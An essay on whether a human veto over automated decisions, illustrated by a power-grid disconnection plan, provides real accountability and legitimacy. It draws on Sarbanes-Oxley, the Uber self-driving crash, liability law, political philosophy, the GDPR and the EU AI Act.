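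Rival armies have no regulator to slow them all down equally. An army that waits for human approval risks facing an enemy that doesn't, and it may be less willing to take that risk if it believes the side that strikes first will win. An agreement between the two could help, but each would need a way to tell whether a person on the other side was taking the time to decide.

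## Does a human signature make someone accountable?

A timer can hold up a plan as well as the grid manager can, but nobody can question a timer, sue it or dismiss it. If a disconnection harms patients at the dialysis clinic, their families will want to know who approved it, and the manager's name is on the form. Making her accountable in this way might provide any of three things:

- *An explanation.* Somebody has to say why the plan went ahead.
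- *Someone to penalise.* A court or an employer can punish her or make her pay.
- *A motive.* If she expects to answer for the result, she has a reason to demand better evidence before she signs.

Explanations and penalties come after the harm. They may matter a great deal to the patients, and an inquiry can help others avoid the same mistake. But only the motive can directly stop a bad plan from going ahead that evening.

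A manager who can't evaluate the program's reasoning also can't explain much about the decision. She can say that the program recommended the plan, that its record was good and that nobody had phoned with a warning. Even if all of this is true, the families still won't know why the program chose their district.

### What liability can buy

Liability improves decisions only if the person who bears it can do something useful about the risk. Suppose the law fines the manager whenever she approves a bad plan but never when she refuses a good one. Refusing is then always safer for her. In the earlier grid example, where one plan in 1,000 is bad, the region gains about 0.9 units per plan if she approves everything and nothing if she refuses everything. Fining her for refusing good plans as well wouldn't help her tell them from bad ones.

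Her employer has more options. Suppose the program proposes one plan each evening, one plan in 1,000 is bad, and each bad plan does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is then 36.5 units a year. Separate line sensors would cost 5 units a year and expose half of the bad plans in time for her to refuse them. They would prevent about 18 units of harm a year, so they would be worth their cost to the region.

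If the company has to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the sensors save it 1.8 units, which is less than they cost, so it won't buy them. It has a financial reason to buy them once its share exceeds about 27%. If the law puts the whole loss on the manager, only the manager has a strong reason to want the sensors, but the manager can't order them.

The person who signs wants better evidence to protect herself, and everyone else benefits if she can get it. This benefit is separate from that of engineers submitting fewer bad plans because they expect a refusal.

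### Executives who sign for the accounts

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify personally that, as far as they know, its financial reports contain no untrue statement and fairly present its finances. The chief executive of a large company can't recheck millions of transactions, just as the grid manager can't redo the optimisation.

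They also have to vouch for the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for catching errors and theft, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. This keeps executives from protecting themselves by knowing as little as possible, as they could if the law punished only lies about the figures. An executive who certifies that he has evaluated the controls, but never looked at them, has made a false statement about his own conduct.

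Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act adds criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison for knowing or wilful violations. An early law-journal comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, argued for criminalising recklessness too.

The evidence that executives responded by improving controls is encouraging but incomplete. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act in *SOX after Ten Years*. A 1977 law already required companies' controls to give reasonable assurance of accurate records. They point out that the Act didn't order companies to change those controls, but Section 404 forced companies to disclose weaknesses and required most of them to pay an auditor to assess the controls. They conclude that disclosure and market pressure together led to significant changes in control systems.

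The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's financial reports. "SOX after Ten Years", a 2014 review of research on the Act, finds that financial reporting seems to have improved since it passed, but that the evidence that the Act caused this is weak. The review could not establish whether the Act's total benefits exceeded its costs. The Act also brought in a new audit regulator and more independent audit committees, so it is hard to know how much of any improvement to credit to the executives' fear of liability.

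Executives may have less to fear from section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than its text suggests. CLM's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), a law firm's review of five years of enforcement, found that the Securities and Exchange Commission was disinclined to pursue violations of section 302 unless there was also fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. An executive who signs carelessly therefore has little to fear if the accounts turn out to be sound, but still has the motive that matters here, a reason to care whether they are.

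More recent figures show that certification often coexists with poor controls. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which companies had to correct their published accounts. In 67 of them, the company cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses. The Act exempts some companies from the auditor's assessment, but not from the executives' certification. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) cited both problems, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%).

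This might mean an outside check adds something a signature doesn't. But a gap that size could easily be chance in a sample this small, and GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent companies generally. The sample also includes only companies whose accounts went wrong, so we can't tell from it how many errors the executives' controls prevented.

People who have a motive to demand evidence can also end up just collecting paperwork. In testimony to Congress, Cunningham (2025) argued that companies may design controls that are easy to audit instead of controls that work, and that strong controls don't guarantee accurate accounts. His view was the more common one at that hearing, where, according to Thomson Reuters, Coates was the only witness to praise the Act's benefits.

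Many executives ask the managers below them to sign their own certificates. The grid manager could likewise ask the data team to certify each evening that its list of working lines is current. If the team phones the repair crews before signing, she gets information that the program may lack, but if the team signs without checking, the certificate only helps her defend herself at the inquiry.

The executives also have powers that she doesn't. They can hire accountants, replace the software and correct a figure before they sign, and they have weeks to do it. The comparison therefore supports making the grid company's chief executive certify the optimisation program and the checks around it, but gives much less support to making the duty manager sign for each plan.

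### Can someone accept responsibility in advance?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. *The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, is the classic statement of the problem. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator has been held responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that they cannot, in principle, predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, and so can't be morally responsible or liable for it. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

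The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his argument as a matter of degree: the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. That version fits a veto better, because the manager has some control. She could have stopped the plan but had no reason to, like a courier who delivers a sealed parcel without knowing it contains a bomb. People would blame the courier only if he had ignored a sign that something was wrong.

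One reply to Matthias is that a person can close the gap by accepting responsibility in advance, as part of a role. For example, someone who guarantees a friend's loan agrees to pay if the friend doesn't, even though she can't control how he spends the money. A grid manager could likewise agree to answer for whatever the program does on her shift.

A signature can serve as a promise that creates a duty to pay or to explain, which gives a victim somebody to go to. But it can't make the signer guilty of missing a fault she had no way to find. At most, she might be guilty of accepting a job she knew nobody could do, or of certifying that she had checked a plan when she hadn't.

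The guarantor also knows the size of the loan and can refuse. The manager may have to accept the role to keep her job, and the harm from a bad plan could exceed her lifetime earnings. If she can't pay, her promise gives the victims very little. Agreeing to answer for a decision also doesn't give her the right to make it, which is a question of legitimacy.

### The moral crumple zone

Whether blame is fair usually depends on what a person knew and could control, but people often blame whoever was nearest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described how responsibility for an accident can fall on a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

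One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators thought the system had too much water when it had too little, so they shut off emergency cooling pumps, which was a serious mistake. But they had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored trouble with the plant's filters. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

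Formal rules can also put the blame on the human. Elish notes that under American certification standards, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a confusing handover causes a crash, none of the certified equipment counts as having failed, and only the pilot is left to blame. A grid company could do the same with a veto. If its rules say that the program only recommends and the manager decides, every bad disconnection is by definition her bad decision.

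Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused it to indicate that it had not delivered a dose when it had, and technicians gave patients massive overdoses as a result. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and newspapers reported a computer mistake. Elish suggests several reasons the technicians weren't blamed, including that they had no way of knowing about the malfunction and that months of inquiry preceded the publicity.

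Unlike the technicians, the grid manager signed an approval form, so the public may blame her even though she may be no better able than they were to spot a fault. A signature looks like evidence that the person who signed made a judgement, even if she had nothing to base one on.

### The Uber crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong, which put her on the loop. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds:

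| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded its record of her movement at each change. |
| 1.2 | It determined that a collision was imminent, but suppressed braking for a second without alerting Vasquez. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up at the road. |
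| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away. |

Uber's engineers had not designed the system to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

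Vasquez had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. The NTSB found her phone was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The NTSB calculated that a driver watching the road could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the last bend. It named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

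It also criticised Uber for its poor assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers. The company had removed a second employee from the test cars. It had cameras that could have shown whether drivers were watching the road, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

The criminal cases went differently. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", saying only that she had reached this conclusion after a thorough review of the evidence. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised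 probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car.

Chiodo and colleagues use this case to illustrate human scapegoating, but they go too far in writing that the law failed to hold the company accountable "in any way or form". Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019). It also had to give its data to federal investigators, who published a detailed account of its failures. But no court decided how much of the blame belonged to Uber, and only the driver was convicted of a crime.

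Vasquez is an imperfect example of someone who took the blame without having control. She only needed to watch the road, not understand the software, and the NTSB thought that watching would probably have been enough. The complaint that fits her case best is that she took too much of the blame, because Uber had given her a task at which people predictably fail. The grid manager would have a better defence, because she could pay perfect attention to the plan and still have no way to find its flaw.

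After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's emergency braking on. Vasquez's conviction can't have prompted these safety changes, because prosecutors had not yet charged her. The publicity, the settlement or the prospect of further claims might have prompted them.

### Clear blame and clear explanations

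Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between knowing who is responsible for a result and knowing how it came about. The more often a machine requests input, the easier its process is to explain, but the harder it is to tell which human or machine choices led to a failure.

A bare veto makes it easy to establish who could have prevented the harm, but not who caused the error. The log shows that the manager approved the plan at 7:42 p.m., when she could have rejected it. The error might lie in the demand forecast, the list of working lines or the program's way of weighing them. The opacity that kept her from evaluating the plan also makes it hard for investigators to trace the fault to anyone else, so her approval may be the only human act they can identify with confidence.

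Chiodo and colleagues also say that in simple arrangements the human effectively decides both whether to use the system and whether to use its output. In a large organisation, different people usually make these decisions. The grid company's directors chose the program years ago, and the manager inherited it. Giving someone only a veto can leave the process unexplained and also place responsibility on the wrong person.

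The trade-off may also be less strict than they suggest for short exchanges. Suppose the program asks the manager five yes-or-no questions before choosing a plan, and always gives the same plan for the same data and answers. An investigator can rerun it with all 32 combinations of answers and see which ones would have spared the clinic. Perhaps the program would have chosen another district if either the manager had said that the clinic had no generator or an engineer had entered the correct line limit. In that case both people contributed to the harm, and dividing responsibility between them is more accurate than assigning it all to whoever signed last.

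This method soon becomes impractical as the number of questions grows, especially if later questions depend on earlier answers. For long conversations with a machine, Chiodo and colleagues are probably right that even a full record may not show how much each human answer mattered.

### What would give the signature more weight

The person who signs should have some power over whether the organisation uses the system at all. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, complains that companies expect human reviewers to take responsibility but give them no power, and argues that executives and designers should answer for the system instead. Alternatively, companies could give reviewers more power. The grid manager, for example, could have the right to suspend the program and return to an older planning method until engineers had investigated.

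This power suits what she can judge, because she can notice that the program's results have got worse even if she can't tell whether tonight's plan is bad. If one plan in 1,000 is normally bad and faults are independent, two or more bad plans in a 30-day month should happen about once in 2,300 months. If she sees two, she has a strong reason to suspend the program, even though she can't follow the reasoning behind either plan.

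She can do this only if she has access to a record of the outcomes of earlier plans, the near misses, the changes engineers have made to the software and the warnings other managers have raised. The record would also make blame fairer, because an inquiry could establish what she knew when she signed and whether the company had kept a known fault from her.

Liability should also reach the people who built the system and chose to use it, since they can usually do more than the signer to make it safe. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could borrow from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had breathed asbestos dust at several jobs, and nobody could tell which employer's dust had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament made each employer liable for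 the full amount in mesothelioma cases, because victims would otherwise lose part of their compensation whenever an employer had gone out of business. A rule for sharing liability over AI would also have to settle whether the victim or the other defendants bear a failed software company's share.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American jury divided responsibility between a driver and the maker of his car's software. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida reached for a dropped phone, and his car killed a young woman. In August 2025, the jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to him and one-third to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla contested the verdict. In the earlier example, where the threshold was about 27%, a one-third share would be enough to make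 the grid company buy the sensors, and the manager would still have a reason to pay attention.

The European Union has moved in a similar direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to put into national law. The directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim against its maker without proving negligence. If the maker defies a court order to disclose evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective, which gives companies a reason to keep good records and disclose them. The directive covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss a person suffers when a bank follows an algorithm's advice and wrongly refuses a loan.

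## Does a human decision make the outcome legitimate?

A person can be answerable for a decision without having the right to make it. Suppose a retired engineer who plans power cuts better than anyone on the staff slips into the control room and disconnects a district. Even if his plan is the best available and he is willing to pay for any damage, he has no right to carry it out. The duty manager does have that right, even if she would have picked a worse plan, because parliament passed an electricity law, a regulator licensed the company under it, and the company put her on shift.

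Suppose an impostor in a company jacket does the same thing. Residents who saw him at work would probably assume he was entitled to do it. The engineer has expertise but no authority, while the impostor has neither and only looks legitimate. Philosophers usually use "legitimacy" to mean rightful authority. Social scientists often use it to mean people's belief that an authority is rightful, which is much easier to measure.

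The engineer is human too, so a decision can't be legitimate just because a human made it. The manager's approval can make the outcome legitimate only if her authority covers plans whose reasoning she can't evaluate.

### A right to be wrong

American presidents sometimes overrule generals who know far more about war than they do. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, holds that civilian leaders in a democracy have a "right to be wrong" about military matters. In a 2021 article, he and the historian Richard Kohn explain that this authority comes from the voters, who choose leaders and can remove them, and from the Constitution and the laws, rather than from superior wisdom. Leaders therefore keep the right to decide even when they choose badly.

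In 2022, former defense secretaries and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the principle in an open letter quoted by Mediaite. They wrote that civilian leaders may insist on a policy that later proves mistaken, and that officers should help make the orders wise and ethical and must then carry them out if they are legal. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) calls civilian leaders' right to make such mistakes the principal norm for democracies, but adds that it strains military professionalism.

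If generals could overrule a president whenever they understood a war better, they could do so most of the time, and voters would lose control of the army. For the same reason, a machine that understood a war better than either of them wouldn't gain a right to command anyone, however capable it became. This is probably the best argument that a final human decision can be worth something even if the person can't follow the machine's reasoning.

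John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) sets out an argument for "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best, which the philosopher David Estlund attacked. The argument's premises are that some political decisions are better than others by a standard independent of how people reached them, and that some people are better at identifying the good ones. Its conclusion is that decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have the authority to make them.

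Estlund objects to the last step. A doctor may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but that doesn't entitle her to lock his fridge. Her knowledge is a reason for her to offer advice and for him to listen. A right to rule needs a further justification, which Estlund thinks must appeal to reasons that the people being ruled can understand and accept.

Estlund's point doesn't give the grid manager authority, because knowing less than the program doesn't give her a right to rule either. He also thinks that a fair procedure isn't enough for authority. Tossing a coin between two policies is fair, and he argues that democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to do better than chance. The program and the manager together might easily do better than chance, but if her refusals are unrelated to the quality of the plans, the improvement comes entirely from the program.

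A defender of the veto could be content for the machine to find good plans and the human to authorise them.

### Deciding without the reasons

Two critics deny that authority and reasons can be separated so neatly. Scott Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), imagines that mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. To settle the matter, a dozen people who aren't mathematicians listen to each side and decide. Anyone who cared about the truth would doubt this procedure, but courts use one disturbingly like it when scientific experts contradict each other.

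Brewer says that judges and jurors who can't evaluate the science choose between experts by their credentials, reputation and demeanour, and he argues that these choices are "epistemically arbitrary". In his view, a person can avoid an arbitrary choice only by understanding the aims and methods of science, and most judges and jurors don't understand them. Their verdicts are therefore often unjustified by the law's own standards. Brewer thinks the rule of law includes a norm of "intellectual due process", under which officials must not reason arbitrarily when they apply a law to somebody.

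The judge in Brewer's courtroom holds her office lawfully and may be entirely impartial, but Brewer still thinks the losing side has a legitimate complaint. If he is right, an official's authority to decide doesn't guarantee that a particular decision is rightful.

This argument concerns a different kind of decision from Feaver's, so the two need not conflict. The decision to fight a war depends partly on what a country values and how much risk it will accept, and voters can reasonably leave that to someone they elected. Whether a drug caused a woman's illness is a question of fact, and she is entitled to more than the judge's best guess about which expert looked honest. Courts allow appeals because judges don't have a right to be wrong about the cases in front of them.

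The manager's decision involves both kinds of question. If she refuses to cut off a dialysis clinic because she thinks no saving justifies the danger to patients, she is making a choice about values, and somebody with authority has to make it. If she approves the plan because she believes the line would otherwise overload, she is relying on a claim she can't assess. Her authority entitles her to make the choice about values, but it isn't evidence that the line would overload.

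Brewer's standard may be too strict. If accredited experts are right 80% of the time and unaccredited ones 50%, a juror who prefers the accredited expert isn't choosing arbitrarily, even if she understands none of the science. But lawyers can usually find an expert with impressive credentials for either side, and then jurors have little to judge by except the experts' demeanour.

Edward Cheng, in *The Consensus Rule*, proposes that courts ask jurors whether the scientific community believes that drug A causes disease X, instead of whether it actually does. Cheng thinks lay people are more competent to judge what scientists believe. The grid company could ask its manager whether independent engineers consider the program reliable on evenings like this one. She might be able to find out, but the answer would be about the program in general, and it wouldn't help her if tonight's plan were a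 rare bad one. If the program is new and its code is secret, there may also be no independent engineers with an opinion.

Danaher is more concerned with whether the public can follow a decision than with whether the official reasons well. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part. He concentrates on opacity rather than the common worry about privacy. Legitimate procedures, he argues, must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it leaves less room for both.

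Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. The company's software puts each new item wherever there is space on the shelves, so unrelated products sit next to each other. The workers understand that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything unless the software directs them. Danaher fears that people could adopt each system for making public decisions for good reasons and still end up surrounded by procedures that nobody can follow.

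On his account, people don't need to understand every detail, but they need more than a general description. Taxpayers, for example, must be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses, not just be told that it picks out the people most likely to be cheating. Trade secrets make this harder, as do machine-learning methods that even their programmers can't interpret. A new algorithm also usually runs on top of many older ones, so understanding it alone may explain little.

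Danaher doubts that human review would work as a remedy. If nobody can interpret the system, the reviewer can't either. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and judges will have to take their word for it, so experts will rule in place of the algorithm. This second objection would apply even if a grid manager understood the optimisation perfectly, because the residents of the disconnected district still wouldn't understand it.

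One objection is that government was opaque long before computers. Hardly anyone can follow the model a central bank uses to set interest rates, for example. Danaher accepts this but regards such opacity as a compromise that people should escape if they can. He also concedes that opaque systems have advantages to weigh against the loss. They may be more accurate, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that they could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher notes, however, that programmers can build the same bias into the software.

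It is also possible that opacity isn't wrong in itself. When officials hide their reasons, they may be concealing corruption or preventing people from contesting a mistake. A program doesn't take bribes, so if people could contest its decisions effectively, its opacity might damage legitimacy much less. This argument seems partly right in shifting attention to appeals, but the company that owns the program may have a lot to conceal.

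### Ministers and their advisers

Politicians often approve plans they can't evaluate. A health minister who signs a vaccination schedule is rarely an immunologist, and few people think the schedule is illegitimate for that reason. If her signature is enough to make the schedule legitimate, why isn't the grid manager's enough for the machine's plan?

Feaver and Kohn's account of civilian control suggests an answer, because the right to be wrong comes with other powers. They say it includes a right to hear workable options that fit what the president wants, even ones the officers think are bad, if only so that the president can see why. Officers who hide options or information undermine the process. Feaver and Kohn also dislike senior officers calling what they offer "best military advice". Civilians tend to hear the phrase as a threat, since "best" implies that there is only one acceptable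 choice and that a president who rejects it will suffer if the advice leaks.

Presidents get conflicting advice. In 2006, some distinguished officers advised George W. Bush to send more troops to Iraq and others advised against it. Feaver and Kohn say the challenge for civilian leaders, as Abraham Lincoln learned, is to decide which generals to listen to.

A program that sends one plan with two buttons is offering advice in the form they complain about. The grid manager's position differs from the president's in several ways:

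| Power | President advised by generals | Grid manager advised by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasons | Can question the generals and follow up weak answers | None, or an explanation that may not match how the program found the plan |
| Ask for another plan | Yes | No |
| Get a second opinion | From other officers or civilian staff | Only if the company runs another program |
| Replace the adviser | Yes | No, the directors decide |
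| Lose office if voters object | Yes | No |

A president can use all of these powers without being able to judge the military reasoning. He can notice when a general has no answer to what happens if the enemy closes a port, or when two generals contradict each other about how long supplies will last. Brewer might object that jurors also watch lawyers cross-examine experts and, in his view, still choose arbitrarily. But a president, unlike a juror, works with the same generals for years, finds out which of them were right and can dismiss the others.

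A company could give its manager some of these powers by having the program offer three different plans, or by buying a second program from another firm, preferably one with its own data. Questioning is harder to reproduce. A language model will answer any number of questions, but its answers may be as poor a record of how it reached its recommendation as GPT-4's rationales were. A general can mislead a president too, but he risks his career if another officer contradicts him.

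Dismissal is a real power only if somebody else can take over. A president who fires a general can appoint another. Workers in Danaher's warehouse couldn't go back to finding things by hand, because the software has arranged the shelves in a way that only it can navigate. Similarly, if a grid company had let its own planners retire, its directors would be formally free to drop the program but would have nothing to replace it with.

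Some arguments for a human decision don't depend on what the person knows. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson that equality requires those who judge to be people who could be judged themselves. The grid manager meets this condition, since her own home could lose power. However, if she approves whatever the program proposes, the judgement isn't really hers. People sometimes want no human judgement at all. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of lotteries, which appeal to people in some high-stakes cases because nobody decides who deserves what. A lottery would be less legitimate if an official could veto the winner.

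People might do better to use their authority earlier. Baum and Laux describe "anticipatory" oversight, in which people set limits on what a system may do before it acts, watch how it behaves and revise the limits. An elected council could rule that no plan may cut off a clinic without a working generator, or that no district may lose power twice in a month. Residents could understand these rules, argue about them and vote out the councillors who made them, even though nobody could follow how the program found a plan that complied. This wouldn't satisfy Danaher completely, because the reason for cutting power to one permitted district rather than another would still be obscure. But the values in the plan would be based on a public decision, which the manager's signature at 7:42 p.m. does not provide.

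### Where European law draws the line

European law has restricted fully automated decisions since a 1995 directive. Article 22 of the GDPR, which replaced the earlier rule, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, explain her side and contest the decision.

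Green worries that any nominal human step is enough to avoid Article 22. But guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, requires human oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A bare veto may not meet this standard, because blocking an automated loan refusal doesn't grant the loan.

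The EU Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. It told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend.

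The court disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. If only the bank's step had counted, the agency would not have owed the applicant an explanation of an automated decision, and the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

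*SCHUFA* is close to a legal version of the ceremonial view. A bank employee made the final decision, but the court treated the score on her screen as the decision. It didn't say how much reliance on a score is too much, so a bank could try to avoid the ruling with a few token overrides, as offices can under the guidance Green surveyed.

In February 2025 the court dealt with reasons more directly in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If she learned, for example, that she would have passed with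 two more years at the same address, she could check the company's records or argue that her address shouldn't matter. Such an explanation comes closer to what Danaher wants than a signature does, and it doesn't require anyone to follow the whole calculation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has a different stated aim, which is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. She doesn't have to be able to follow how it reached a particular result. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must also separately confirm a match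 before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

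The grid program shows how the two laws can leave a gap. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so Article 14 would probably apply, and the company would need an overseer who could stop the program. Article 22 probably wouldn't apply, because it protects individuals from decisions based on data about them, and the program is choosing a district. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but that right doesn't cover critical infrastructure. Residents would therefore have some legal protection against an incompetent overseer, but under these provisions they would have no right to know why their district lost power.

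### What people accept

Experiments suggest that people see automated decisions as more legitimate when a person is involved. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) had participants rate short descriptions of public decisions that varied in importance, errors and form of human oversight. Putting a human in the loop raised perceived legitimacy, even when the decisions were likely to involve significant errors. The effect was largest for weighty decisions such as parole, policing and healthcare.

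Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 people about EU policies made by politicians, by an AI system or by both together. Participants tended to regard decisions by the AI alone as illegitimate. They thought politicians deciding alone gave citizens more of a say than politicians and AI deciding together, but rated these two arrangements about equally on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. The study predates most people's experience of talking to an AI system, so attitudes may have changed since.

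Supporters of the veto can cite these results as evidence that people value having a human in charge, and argue that a government should respect this. Critics can answer that participants read about a human in the loop and presumably imagined someone who checks the machine's work. If so, a veto held by someone who cannot check that work would raise the ratings as much as a real one, and the experiments would be measuring how well the appearance of human control reassures people. The finding about errors fits the critics' view well.

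A better experiment would tell some participants what the person making the final decision can actually do. Suppose people rate the legitimacy of an automated benefits decision at 3 out of 7, and at 4.5 if they read that an official makes the final decision. A third group could read that the official can't evaluate the program's reasoning and approves 99 of every 100 recommendations. If the rating fell back to about 3, the extra 1.5 points would have come from a false belief about the official's role. If it stayed near 4.5, people would seem to value the human decision for its own sake. Neither result would settle whether the official's authority was rightful, because the ratings measure only whether people see the decision as legitimate.

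Appearances matter to some extent. People are more likely to accept a ruling against them if the procedure looks fair, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that American judges must withdraw from cases in which they merely appear biased. But a judge who withdraws gives up a case she might have decided well so that nobody has to take her impartiality on trust, whereas people who rely on an empty veto are trusting a check that does not exist.

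There may be more honest ways to get the same acceptance. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but that offering a hearing and an understandable decision could offset the difference. A person can also use a hearing and a reason to get a wrong decision changed.

People's views of who should rightfully decide can also depend on which party benefits. In a survey of 1,921 Americans in June 2019, nearly 40% said a president should approve a military mission that senior officers supported even if he thought it wasn't worthwhile. Just over half said he should drop a mission the officers opposed, even if he believed in it. Large parts of the public apparently don't accept a president's right to be wrong, or accept it only for presidents they like. In 2013, under Barack Obama, 34% of Republicans and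 9% of Democrats thought a wartime president should basically follow the generals' advice. By 2019, under Donald Trump, the figures were 11% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats, although the president's constitutional authority over the generals hadn't changed.
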